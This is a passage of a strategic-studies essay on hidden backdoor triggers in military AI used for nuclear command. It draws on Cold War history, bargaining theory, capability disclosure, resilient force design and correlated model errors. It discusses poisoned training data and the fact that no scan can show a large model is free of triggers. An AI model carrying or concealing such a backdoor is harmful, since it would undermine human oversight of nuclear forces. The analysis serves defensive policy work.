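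In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider says she began this research expecting uncertainty to be the main route to war. In her games, however, uncertainty slowed people down, while cyber capabilities made them more confident.

She also describes a problem that a short game about cabinet decisions may miss, one that would affect the officers leaders depend on in a real crisis. As a young officer in South Korea, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague explained that a few sensors often malfunctioned at that time of day, so she could ignore the track and still trust the rest of the picture. With the many sensors now in use, she thinks she would have to believe everything on the screen or none of it.

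### The Soviet war scare

The early 1980s provide a historical test case because Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that would destroy their ability to respond. New American missiles, due in Europe in late 1983, could reach Soviet command centres quickly. Soviet leaders feared enemy missiles rather than faults in their own software, but such an attack, like a hidden backdoor, could stop orders from reaching surviving weapons.

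In May 1981 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov told senior KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. They launched Project RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect the preparations. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe the project in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The KGB set aside 300 posts for it and listed 292 possible warning signs. Its officers watched government buildings and the White House car park. In 1983 the KGB also asked its London station about blood supplies and the movements of church leaders and bankers.

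Searching for a backdoor could increase the fear that prompted the search. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow then became more alarmed and demanded more reports. A state that suspected a backdoor in its AI could fall into the same cycle if it ordered its engineers to report every odd result, because models without backdoors also make errors.

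In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses the case to show the danger of trusting machines too much. The case also shows that doubt about a state's own systems can prevent a mistake.

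Two months later NATO practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe about a nonexistent alert at American bases. The telegrams implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

Some historians consider this the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others think the danger has been exaggerated. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA's history centre, Fischer (1997) concluded that Soviet fears were probably genuine. He also wrote that the superpowers were not then in any crisis likely to escalate into full-scale nuclear war.

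After reading the Stasi files, Fischer said he and other commentators had been too impressed by the stark tone of the KGB cables and Gordievsky's accounts. The files show that in 1981 Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He added that he might be wrong. In May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he did not think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

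Nate Jones, who wrote another part of the same collection, sees more danger in the files. He thinks the full list of warning signs makes RYaN look more rational than earlier accounts did. In his reading, intelligence chiefs who met in August 1984 were clearly worried that false warnings could lead Soviet forces to strike preemptively. Fischer himself thought RYaN's logic implied preemption, even though KGB cables referred to retaliation.

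The files are too incomplete to show what Soviet leaders believed during Able Archer. No RYaN report from November 1983 has surfaced, and the Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985. Years of fear clearly led to more spying and closer monitoring, but not to a Soviet attack. That fits the restraint in the wargames, but it is only one case, and Soviet leaders seem to have doubted that a Western attack was imminent.

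### Responses short of attack

A state that doubts its forces can raise their alert level. Bombers and mobile missiles are harder to destroy once they leave their bases, and crews on alert can respond sooner. But a higher alert does not remove a planted trigger, and a rival may take it as preparation for a strike. In the games by Schneider and colleagues, teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert in the second scenario, while almost 90% of those with an exploit did so. An alert may therefore be a better sign that a state plans to attack than that it fears sabotage.

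Predelegation and automation reduce the pressure to strike early, because they let a force retaliate after its leaders are dead or cut off. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to make such retaliation possible, though sources disagree about how it worked and whether it was fully deployed. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets to transmit the order.

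Horowitz expects states with less confidence in their second strike to accept more of the accident risk that automation brings, and suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States would. Automation is a particularly poor remedy for a state that suspects a backdoor in its systems, because it means relying on more software when the state has least reason to trust it.

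Returning to manual control deals with the suspected model more directly. Officers could compare sensor readings themselves and send orders over older radio links. Some players in the large wargame also wanted to move nuclear command away from digital systems. Manual control works only if crews have practised without the model and the older equipment still exists. It would also be slower, which matters if an attack leaves less than half an hour for a decision. A state could find out how much time it would lose only by making the change in peacetime.

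A government can also seek talks. CSIS's players, especially those who knew little about the rival's AI, wanted direct contact to prevent misunderstandings. Horowitz proposes that states share information about accidents involving autonomous systems, under an agreement modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. He expects it to work best in peacetime.

Talks could lower *p*, the chance that the rival attacks, without requiring the owner to prove that its model has no backdoor. But asking about a suspected trigger would reveal that the owner doubts its own deterrent, and a rival that never planted one may see an advantage in letting the doubt continue.

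## Can a rival gain by claiming to have penetrated military AI?

A rival that has planted a hidden trigger in another state's military AI could keep it secret for a war, or announce it and demand something in return. A rival that has planted nothing could make the same announcement, and the targeted state would struggle to disprove it because no scan can show that a large model is free of triggers. No state is publicly known to have made such a claim about a nuclear force's AI, so the evidence comes from bargaining theory and from how states have handled other military secrets.

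### Why secret access makes bargaining harder

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that a state can show an enemy its nuclear missiles without making them much less dangerous, because the enemy has no good defence against them, whereas hackers usually lose their access once the target learns of it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of discovering it.

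The argument then draws on theories that treat war as a failure of bargaining. War harms both sides, so two states that expect the same outcome should prefer to settle. They are more likely to fight if they expect different outcomes. Visible nuclear arsenals keep their expectations similar, but secret access to an enemy's command system makes them diverge, because only the attacker knows that the balance has changed.

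The attacker would lose its advantage by correcting the victim's mistake. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet in response.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to war. Suppose the victim in a nuclear crisis must either stand firm or give way. It loses 10 units if it gives way. If it stands firm, it gains 10 when the attacker backs down and loses 100 when the attacker fights. If *q* is the chance that the attacker fights, the average result of standing firm is 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. This is better than losing 10 as long as *q* is below about 18%.

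The victim trusts its deterrent and puts *q*, the chance that the attacker will fight, at 5%, so it stands firm. But the attacker has secretly disabled the deterrent and is 60% likely to fight, so standing firm leads to an average loss of 56. The victim would have given way if it had known.

Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is better able to break in, and the weak one may go to the brink of war because it overestimates its own deterrent. Their argument is theoretical, but the wargame by Schneider and colleagues offers some support, since only teams that could hack the enemy's command system used nuclear weapons. The argument also assumes that the attacker trusts its access. An attacker that doubted its trigger would work would have less reason to bargain hard.

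If the victim discovers the intrusion, or wrongly believes it has found one, the outcome depends on whether it thinks it can repair the system. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish these cases:

| | Rival has no access | Rival has access |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim detects nothing** | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| **Victim believes it is compromised and can't repair the system** | Rival can bluff | Rival can coerce |
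| **Victim believes it has repaired the system** | Hostility may spiral | Hostility may spiral |

A rival can profit from such a claim only if the victim is in the middle row. Even then, Gartzke and Lindsay expect the advantage to be brief, and the victim may abandon any deal once it has repaired its system. They also warn that the victim might use its weapons early for fear of losing them, although doubt about those weapons can make a first strike less attractive.

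### What a claim is worth without proof

Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has penetrated its military AI. Suppose also that the rival would announce a real penetration with 50% probability, since it might prefer to save the trigger for a war, and would bluff with 30% probability if it had not penetrated the AI.

Out of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have access, and 50 of those would announce it. Of the 900 without access, 270 would bluff. Only 50 of the 320 claims would be true, so a claim should raise the owner's belief that the rival has access from 10% to about 16%.

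In the crisis described above, the owner would not give way if it thought penetration was only 16% likely. If the rival is 60% likely to fight with access and 5% likely without it, the overall chance of a fight would be about 14%. The owner would give way only if it thought penetration was at least 24% likely. This assumes that making the claim does not change the rival's willingness to fight.

The same claim could work on an owner that was already worried. If the owner's initial estimate was 20%, the claim would raise it to 29%, and the owner would give way. A rival's claim would therefore work best just after the owner had found another reason for doubt, such as a scanner alarm or the arrest of an employee at the model's developer.

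The claim's value also depends on how often rivals bluff. If a rival without access would bluff 5% of the time, a claim would raise the owner's belief that its AI has been penetrated from 10% to 53%. If it would bluff as often as a real penetrator would announce its access, a claim would not change the owner's belief. Gartzke and Lindsay consider vague cyber threats unconvincing because the target can't distinguish them from casual bluffing. A reputation for skill may help, and they think the exposure of Stuxnet probably made some of America's adversaries more fearful.

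### What a demonstration adds and what it costs

The rival could try to prove its claim by predicting an error that one of the owner's models is about to make. Suppose a rival with real access would succeed 80% of the time, and a bluffer 4% of the time. A bluffer might succeed because it had found an ordinary flaw in the model, or because it had managed to fool the model without a backdoor.

Of the 50 rivals making true claims, 40 would succeed in a demonstration, as would about 11 of the 270 bluffers. A success would therefore raise the owner's belief that the claim is true to about 79%, far above the level at which the owner would give way. A failure would lower that belief to less than 4%, leaving the rival worse off than if it had said nothing.

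A successful demonstration of the backdoor also hurts the rival, because it gives the owner an example of the failure and reveals which model to withdraw. The owner's engineers may work out how the rival planted the trigger and look for the same method elsewhere. If they remove the trigger, the rival loses the chance to use it in a war.

The rival's leverage would last until the owner could do without the model. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a revealed attack may still be useful if the victim can't repair the damage in time, as with a remotely activated implant in hardware that is hard to reach. A trigger in a large model could be similar, because retraining and retesting might take longer than the crisis and nobody has a reliable way to remove a trigger completely. But if crews could work without the model, the owner could switch it off within hours.

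Repair might not restore the owner's confidence either. Suppose the owner has removed one trigger and thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival planted another. It then searches with a method that has a 40% chance of finding a second trigger if there is one. If it finds nothing, its estimate of that chance falls only to 37.5%, still above the 24% at which it would give way. To hold firm, it would need a better search, a model with a different origin, or a way to fight without AI.

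A planted trigger has an advantage over an ordinary network intrusion as a tool of coercion, because a rival that reveals one trigger may make the AI's owner believe in others that do not exist.

### When states reveal their secrets

According to *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020), a state is more likely to reveal a secret military capability in peacetime if it could replace the capability after losing it, or if its rival may be unable to counter it.

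In an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) apply similar tests to the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. The Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air defence messages to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept those messages was useful, but the United States had other ways to collect intelligence. Changing the Soviet communications would also have been expensive, and the air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

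American tracking of Soviet missile submarines met neither condition. The United States tracked them very successfully in the 1960s but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets about the tracking. Green and Long write that the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, as feared, and that the United States took years to recover some of its ability to track them.

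A state that learns of a weakness can also change how it uses its forces. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that as Western tracking improved, Soviet submarines began to operate closer to home, where locally based aircraft and ships protected them. Longer-range missiles made the move possible, and it suited the Soviet preference for defence, so fear of tracking was not the only cause. A bluff about finding submarines would probably be less convincing now. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, finds that AI can improve passive sonar processing but considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

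The evidence for Canopy Wing, the reported American programme against Soviet command systems, comes from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a source in NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay quote the documents from a 2014 article by Fischer. The plans included jamming communications just before an attack so that the Soviets could not retaliate, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines.

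Green and Long think the United States kept Canopy Wing secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Exposure ruined at least one comparable programme, which had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and was meant to exploit weak links in Soviet communications. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), which did not name the programme, reported that James Hall, an American army warrant officer who spied for the Soviets and East Germany, had made it useless.

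The United States has also allegedly used cyber and electronic methods to interfere with North Korean missiles before or during launch. Green and Long point out that if North Korea understood the weaknesses these methods exploit, it could fix them and defeat some or all of the methods. A rumour might be more useful to the United States than a detailed admission. New missiles often fail in tests for ordinary reasons, and engineers who suspected sabotage could waste time looking for it after those failures.

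### Applying the two conditions to AI

A rival could rarely replace a planted trigger quickly. If the rival poisoned a model's training data years ago and the model now runs on a closed network, the rival may have no way to plant another. A rival with an agent at the developer may be able to corrupt the next version, but announcing the first trigger would start an investigation that might expose the agent.

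Whether the owner could counter the trigger depends mostly on how much it relies on the model. An owner with independent warning systems and trained crews could withdraw the model and keep its deterrent. An owner that had built its whole command network around one model would be the most vulnerable to coercion and the most likely to panic, because it might have to choose between a system it distrusted and no working system.

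States sometimes try to reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft worked while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had developed a system to counter stealth aircraft.

This would be harder with a planted trigger. Soviet engineers had to understand stealth to build a radar that could defeat it, but the owner of a compromised model can stop using it without understanding the trigger. A vaguer demonstration would protect the trigger better, but a bluffer could imitate it more easily.

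A rival would at least learn from a demonstration whether its trigger still worked. Holmes warns that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may perform badly or not at all. A rival that can't test its trigger on the live force has the same problem, so even a sincere claim may be wrong.

### What a rival could gain

A rival could gain most easily by making the owner waste money in peacetime. A claim costs almost nothing to make, but investigating it could take months and still not show whether it is true. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities it does not have, to complicate an enemy's planning and undermine its confidence. He also suggests that making competitors worry about their nuclear deterrents could lead them to spend more on protecting those forces and less on conventional ones.

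A false claim could also lead the owner to withdraw a useful military model that nobody had tampered with and rely on a weaker replacement or slower manual work. Suspicion can affect purchases even without a claim of sabotage, as the 2025 dispute over alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chips showed.

A rival could also direct its claim at the owner's allies. Gartzke and Lindsay note that an ally may take risks because it trusts a nuclear guarantee that a hacker has secretly weakened. If the rival persuaded the ally that the guarantee was unreliable, the ally might become more cautious or seek protection elsewhere, even if the owner's engineers did not believe the claim.

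A rival is less likely to win major concessions in a crisis. Lewis (1989), in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, concluded that revealing secret capabilities to stop a crisis would seldom be worthwhile. The technical staff who understood the revelation might fail to convey its importance to their leaders. Even if they succeeded, the leaders might feel politically compelled to continue. Lewis was writing about the United States revealing its own weapons, but leaders would probably find a hidden trigger in a model even harder to assess than a new aircraft.

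Lewis saw more promise in occasional surprises during peacetime. After a few, enemy leaders might stop trusting their staffs' assessments and become more reluctant to attack. A claim to have penetrated a rival's military AI could have a similar effect if it made the rival more cautious. Gartzke and Lindsay also think that states that fear their deterrent is incomplete may behave more carefully.

### What a rival could lose

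A rival that claims to have penetrated a state's military AI may prompt that state to strengthen its forces. If the state trains crews to work without AI or adds a separate warning system, the rival will have drawn attention to a weakness it might have exploited later. Even a bluff could prompt an inspection that uncovers a real backdoor planted by another state.

The owner may also retaliate. Joshua Rovner has argued that states suffer little blowback when they use cyber capabilities openly, but Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, disputes this. A state that admitted to sabotaging a nuclear deterrent would probably provoke a stronger reaction than most hackers do. A bluffer could face sanctions or a counterattack for sabotage it had not committed.

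The most dangerous response would be for the owner to panic. It might raise its alert level or predelegate launch authority, and either step could leave the rival less safe than before it made the claim.

Repeated claims would also lose their effect. Lewis warned that a state using revelations too freely could be dismissed as an "inveterate schemer." Suppose several suspicious claims led the owner to raise its estimate of how often a rival without access would bluff from 30% to 60%. The next claim would lower the owner's estimated probability of penetration from 10% to about 8%, because a rival without access would now be more likely to make a claim than one with access. But the owner may never be able to prove a particular claim false, so a rival might bluff several times before its reputation suffered.

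Revealing a method could also help other states copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss the risk that secret military technology will spread. Publicly demonstrating a working trigger would show every other state that such an attack is possible, and some might try it on the rival's own models.

The owner of a military AI model can answer a claim of penetration with a claim of its own. During the war scare of the early 1980s, the KGB reported that the United States could cripple the Soviet command system by disabling its command centre. Sergei Tarasenko, a Foreign Ministry adviser whom Fischer quotes, helped prepare a paper for the Politburo on a political response. The paper suggested leaking that Moscow knew about the American plans and had taken the necessary measures. The owner of a suspect model could similarly announce that it had replaced the model,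 whether or not it had. A rival with a real backdoor trigger would then have less reason to rely on that trigger in a war.

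## How could forces be built so that one compromised model does not disable them?

A state that could lose any one AI model and still retaliate would have less to fear from a planted trigger, and a rival would gain less by planting one or claiming to have done so. Designers can keep AI out of the steps needed for retaliation, keep a simpler backup, isolate some forces' networks, stop updating software or give each force a different model. These measures don't require the owner to find the trigger, which is useful because no scan can show that a large model has no hidden trigger. However, they add expense, slow the forces down or make them less capable.

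### Keeping AI out of the retaliatory chain

Hays lists the five functions that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review assigns to nuclear command: detecting an attack, planning, conferring with the president, receiving and carrying out his orders, and managing the forces. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 mainly protects the receiving and carrying out of orders. Under its policy statement, AI should not compromise how crews validate orders, or the principle that people must take positive action to carry them out.

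A trigger in a warning model could still prevent retaliation, because the leader might never learn of the attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a fully automated chain that runs from satellites and radars to a recommendation for the leader. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. To avoid this, the owner needs at least one route for warning data that does not pass through AI.

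Lin also suggests that other uses of AI are less risky if people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known right answer, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if a separate safeguard can prevent the worst results of a failure. The last two conditions help most against a planted trigger. A compromised model can pass every comparison with known answers, but a force that works without the model will survive its failure, whatever the cause.

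How much a state loses by excluding AI depends on its weapons. Missiles in silos may have to launch before enemy warheads arrive, so their owner values anything that speeds up warning, while submarines at sea can wait to fire. Lin points out that a state that scrapped its silo missiles could no longer launch them on a false warning, though he takes no position on whether to scrap them. Doing so would have a military disadvantage, since a rival must now use hundreds of warheads to destroy the American silos.

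### A small force with stronger protection

In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, recommended protecting part of the American military to a much higher standard than the rest. The Board sorted attackers into six tiers and placed only a few countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in the top two. Attackers in those top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and many years creating weaknesses in well-protected systems. A state that planted a trigger in a rival's military model would probably belong there too.

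The Board thought that protecting every military system against such attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. In exercises, small teams of Pentagon testers using tools from the internet had disrupted forces so badly that organisers typically had to start again without the hacking.

The Board proposed separating just enough forces to carry out a few essential missions. In its example, the Air Force would choose 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds and keep them apart from the others. They would have no other role, unlike the B-52 bomber, which has both nuclear and conventional missions. The Board expected the separated forces to be slightly less capable than the rest in normal conditions, because they would lose the support of the wider network, but far more capable under a serious cyberattack.

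This proposal was for conventional forces, because the Board wanted a president to be able to respond to a catastrophic cyberattack without using nuclear weapons. The Board also wanted the whole nuclear force to withstand a top-tier cyberattack, but found that nobody had tested most nuclear systems end to end against one.

The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) expanded the idea into a "thin line" of nuclear, conventional and cyber forces that could still strike after the most advanced cyberattack. It recommended that new nuclear systems not connect to networks by default. It also called for an independent team of testers and for the head of Strategic Command to state each year how confident he was that the nuclear force would work. James Miller, who co-chaired the study, told senators that making the key strike systems this resilient was "not a simple task,"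 Federal News Network reported.

### What Washington did with the advice

Congress acted on the advice about testing. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the system at least once a year. The requirement dates from a law passed in December 2017, ten months after the Board's second report, and expires on 31 December 2032.

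The first assessment is classified, but Breaking Defense's *Congress Fears DoD Not Prepared For NC3 Cyber Attacks* (2020) reported that it alarmed Congress. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring Cyber Resiliency of Nuclear Command and Control System* then gave the defence secretary until October 2021 to submit a plan and budget for acting on the findings.

The testing team now has a legal basis too. The U.S. Code's *Strategic cybersecurity program*, a section Congress added in December 2023, provides for an office at the National Security Agency that looks for weaknesses in the most critical military missions. These are nuclear deterrence, selected long-range conventional strikes, offensive cyber operations and homeland missile defence. The first three closely match the Board's thin line. The office must examine each mission from end to end and review plans for new systems before they enter full development.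 The Pentagon's chief AI officer is a member of the programme, but the section doesn't mention planted triggers.

It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon separated any forces. It does not appear to have announced a protected squadron like the one in the Board's example, and some of its plans called for linking systems instead. In 2020 Lieutenant General James Dawkins, then the Air Force's senior officer for nuclear matters, said that the new nuclear command network and the military's new conventional network "must be linked." According to Breaking Defense, he also wanted to preserve minimal communications that would work in the worst case. These aims could conflict, because each link might let a compromised model in a conventional system pass bad data to a nuclear one.

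The organisations that support a protected force can also have weaker security. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* describes an audit of the agency that looks after American warheads. The agency had fully adopted only four of six basic security practices in its ordinary computer systems, including those used for weapons design.

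### Simpler fallbacks

The Board also proposed keeping simplified operating systems in reserve for war. In 2017 it added proposals for old electromechanical equipment, parts from different suppliers and separate communication channels. A force that uses AI could fall back on conventional tracking software, a model small enough for inspectors to test on every possible input, or officers who read the sensors themselves.

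A fallback helps only if someone knows when to use it. If a triggered model discards missile tracks, the crew sees an empty screen and has no reason to switch. The owner can avoid this by running the model and a simpler fallback continuously and treating any disagreement between them as a warning. This requires more staff, and most disagreements will come from ordinary errors. The crew would also have to decide in advance what to do when only the fallback reports an attack, since they couldn't investigate the cause in a few minutes.

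Old equipment can also be compromised. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence bugged 16 IBM electric typewriters at American diplomatic missions in Moscow and Leningrad with devices that transmitted every keystroke. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States learned of this only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service.

People may also lose the skills they need to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But missile crews get far less real practice than doctors, because they never see an actual attack. A military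 could require regular shifts without AI, though work on those shifts would be slower or less accurate.

Even well-trained crews may be too slow, because a rival that uses AI to find mobile missile launchers might locate them faster than manual planners can move them. Commanders can save some time by preparing orders and patrol routes in advance. In its 2017 report, the Defense Science Board accepted weaker connections, and sometimes delays, in exchange for a reliable system. Those drawbacks are easier to accept for a submarine, which can retaliate hours later, than for a missile in a silo.

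### Frozen software

In 2017 the Board advised that, where reliability allowed, the military should change its systems faster than an enemy could plan and build an attack. But each update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with a model, so an owner could instead approve one version and keep it for years.

The two approaches protect against different attacks. Frequent changes can lock out a hacker who depends on a particular weakness in a network. Freezing the software keeps out triggers that would arrive with an update, but it also preserves the model's known flaws and any trigger already in it. A frozen warning model will also become less useful as rivals introduce missiles it was not trained to recognize.

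The owner could instead stagger updates. If one force installs a new version and the others wait a year, a poisoned update can't reach all of them at once. But the trigger will probably stay hidden during that year, and the other forces will then install the poisoned update too. Staggering gives investigators more time to find an intrusion at the developer, but it doesn't protect against a trigger that was in the base model from the start.

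### Why three models may not be three defences

Suppose a state has three nuclear forces, such as submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and gives each a different model. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

A shared cause, such as a common base model, could also compromise all three at once. If the chance of this is 5%, and the chance that all three fail without it is still 0.1%, the total chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. A shared cause half as likely as the compromise of any single model therefore makes complete failure about 50 times more likely.

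Adding a fourth force with its own model would reduce the total only to about 5.0%, because the shared cause would affect that force too. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the total to 2.6%. An owner would do better to investigate what its models have in common than to buy another one. The models might share a base model, training data, a coding assistant or a type of chip.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defence system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

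The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. In fact, this happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Some students had made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem, even though they had worked separately.

Diversity still helped. An average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. The experiment's failure counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37 times on average, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once.

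Language models also make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

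These studies measured accidental errors. Planted triggers could be much less correlated than wrong answers to exam questions, because an insider who poisons one company's fine-tuning data would not affect a competitor's model. But poisoned text on the public web could reach several companies at once, and an enemy could exploit a shared blind spot without planting anything. The figures don't measure how likely a shared trigger is, but they are a good reason not to assume that models from different companies will fail independently.

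### More suppliers, more ways in

A state that buys three models from different companies must vet all three companies and their staff. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single model. Using several models therefore reduces the risk that a rival can disable the whole force, but increases the risk that it can disable at least part of it.

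One compromised model is enough for some attacks. For example, if all three models can see the submarines' patrol schedules, any one of them could leak the schedules to a rival. The owner can reduce this danger by giving each model only the information its own force needs.

For warning models, the danger depends on how the owner combines their outputs. The table assumes that a rival can make a compromised model either miss a real attack or report a false one. The first figure in each cell is for independent compromises, and the second includes the 5% shared cause.

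| Rule for declaring an attack | Chance that the rival can hide an attack | Chance that the rival can fake an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model reports it | 0.1% / 5.1% | 27% / 31% |
| At least two models report it | 2.8% / 7.7% | 2.8% / 7.7% |
| All three models report it | 27% / 31% | 0.1% / 5.1% |

No voting rule minimises both the risk of missing an attack and the risk of a false alarm. A state that mainly fears missing an attack would let any one of the three models raise the alarm, while a state that mainly fears a false alarm would require all three to agree. Majority voting is a reasonable compromise, but with the shared cause included it still leaves a 7.7% chance of either failure, not far below the 10% for a single model. Replacing one of the three models with a sensor channel that doesn't use AI would help, because the shared cause could no longer determine all the votes.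 It could still determine two of the three, so the state would also need a rule for when both AI models disagree with the sensor channel.

Three models also cost more to buy, test and maintain, and the second- and third-best may be noticeably worse than the best. Crews that transfer between forces would have to learn different systems.

### Which designs look threatening

The owner wants to know that it can retaliate, while a rival wants to know that the owner isn't planning to strike first. Some designs reassure both, but others help with a first strike as well as retaliation.

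| Design | The owner | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the retaliatory chain | Reassured, if warning data also has a route without AI | Probably reassured about accidents, but can't easily check |
| Simpler fallbacks | Reassured, if crews practise | Little affected in peacetime, but may be alarmed by a sudden switch in a crisis |
| Separate networks | Reassured, unless the separate force runs the same model | Reassured if only retaliatory forces benefit, alarmed if conventional strike forces do |
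| Frozen software | Partly reassured | Unlikely to notice |
| Different models | Reassured, if they share little | Less confident of disabling every force |

Submarines that can wait for orders over a simple, separate radio link are probably the least threatening option. They protect the owner's ability to retaliate without giving it a new reason to act early. Protecting land-based missiles in the same way is more ambiguous, because a rival can't tell whether the owner would use them to strike first or to retaliate.

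The protected conventional force that the Defense Science Board proposed in 2013 could be more alarming to a rival. It would include long-range bombers, submarines with cruise missiles and possibly conventional ballistic missiles. The Board noted that earlier advocates of such weapons had wanted them partly to threaten "nuclear targets" without using nuclear weapons. A rival could reasonably worry that a force built to survive cyberattack was also meant for a conventional strike on its nuclear forces. But the Board had a good reason for its proposal. In 2017 it warned that if conventional and cyber forces failed, a president could face a decision about nuclear weapons unnecessarily early.

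Moving bombers to a separate network or suddenly replacing warning software during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack, just as a higher alert could. If a country builds its fallbacks in peacetime and practises with them regularly, using them in a crisis will look less unusual.

The owner doesn't have to convince a rival that every force would survive. The Board wrote in 2017 that the United States "does not need 100% confidence to provide effective deterrence," and advised leaders to focus first on reducing an enemy's confidence that it could disrupt American systems. In the example with three forces and a shared cause, the chance that at least one force has a clean model is about 95%. A rival that has compromised one model would still have to find out whether the same attack worked on the other two.

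## What does research on coup-proofing say about loyalty and effectiveness?

A state that isolates a network or falls back on simpler software accepts a less capable force because it can trust that force more. Many rulers have made a similar choice about their soldiers through coup-proofing, the measures they take to keep their own armed forces from overthrowing them. Political scientists have studied how these measures reduce effectiveness in war.

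Arab rulers had good reason to fear coups. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Three succeeded in Syria in 1949 alone. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that many of the skills that win conventional wars also make an army more dangerous to leaders at home. If a country's political institutions are weak and its rulers and officers have a history of conflict, she expects the rulers to guard against a coup first, even when a foreign enemy also threatens them.

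### How rulers control their armies

Quinlivan studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers gave the most sensitive posts to people tied to them by family, tribe or religion. Saddam Hussein relied on relatives and on men from his home town, Tikrit. An officer chosen for such ties may be less able than the officers he displaced. Trusted groups are also small. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. A ruler who wants a large army therefore has to recruit people he trusts less.

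Rulers also build a second army to counter the first. It must be able to fight disloyal units near the capital, but need not be able to win a civil war. It answers to the ruler outside the normal chain of command. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that such forces take resources from the regular army and make it harder for units to coordinate.

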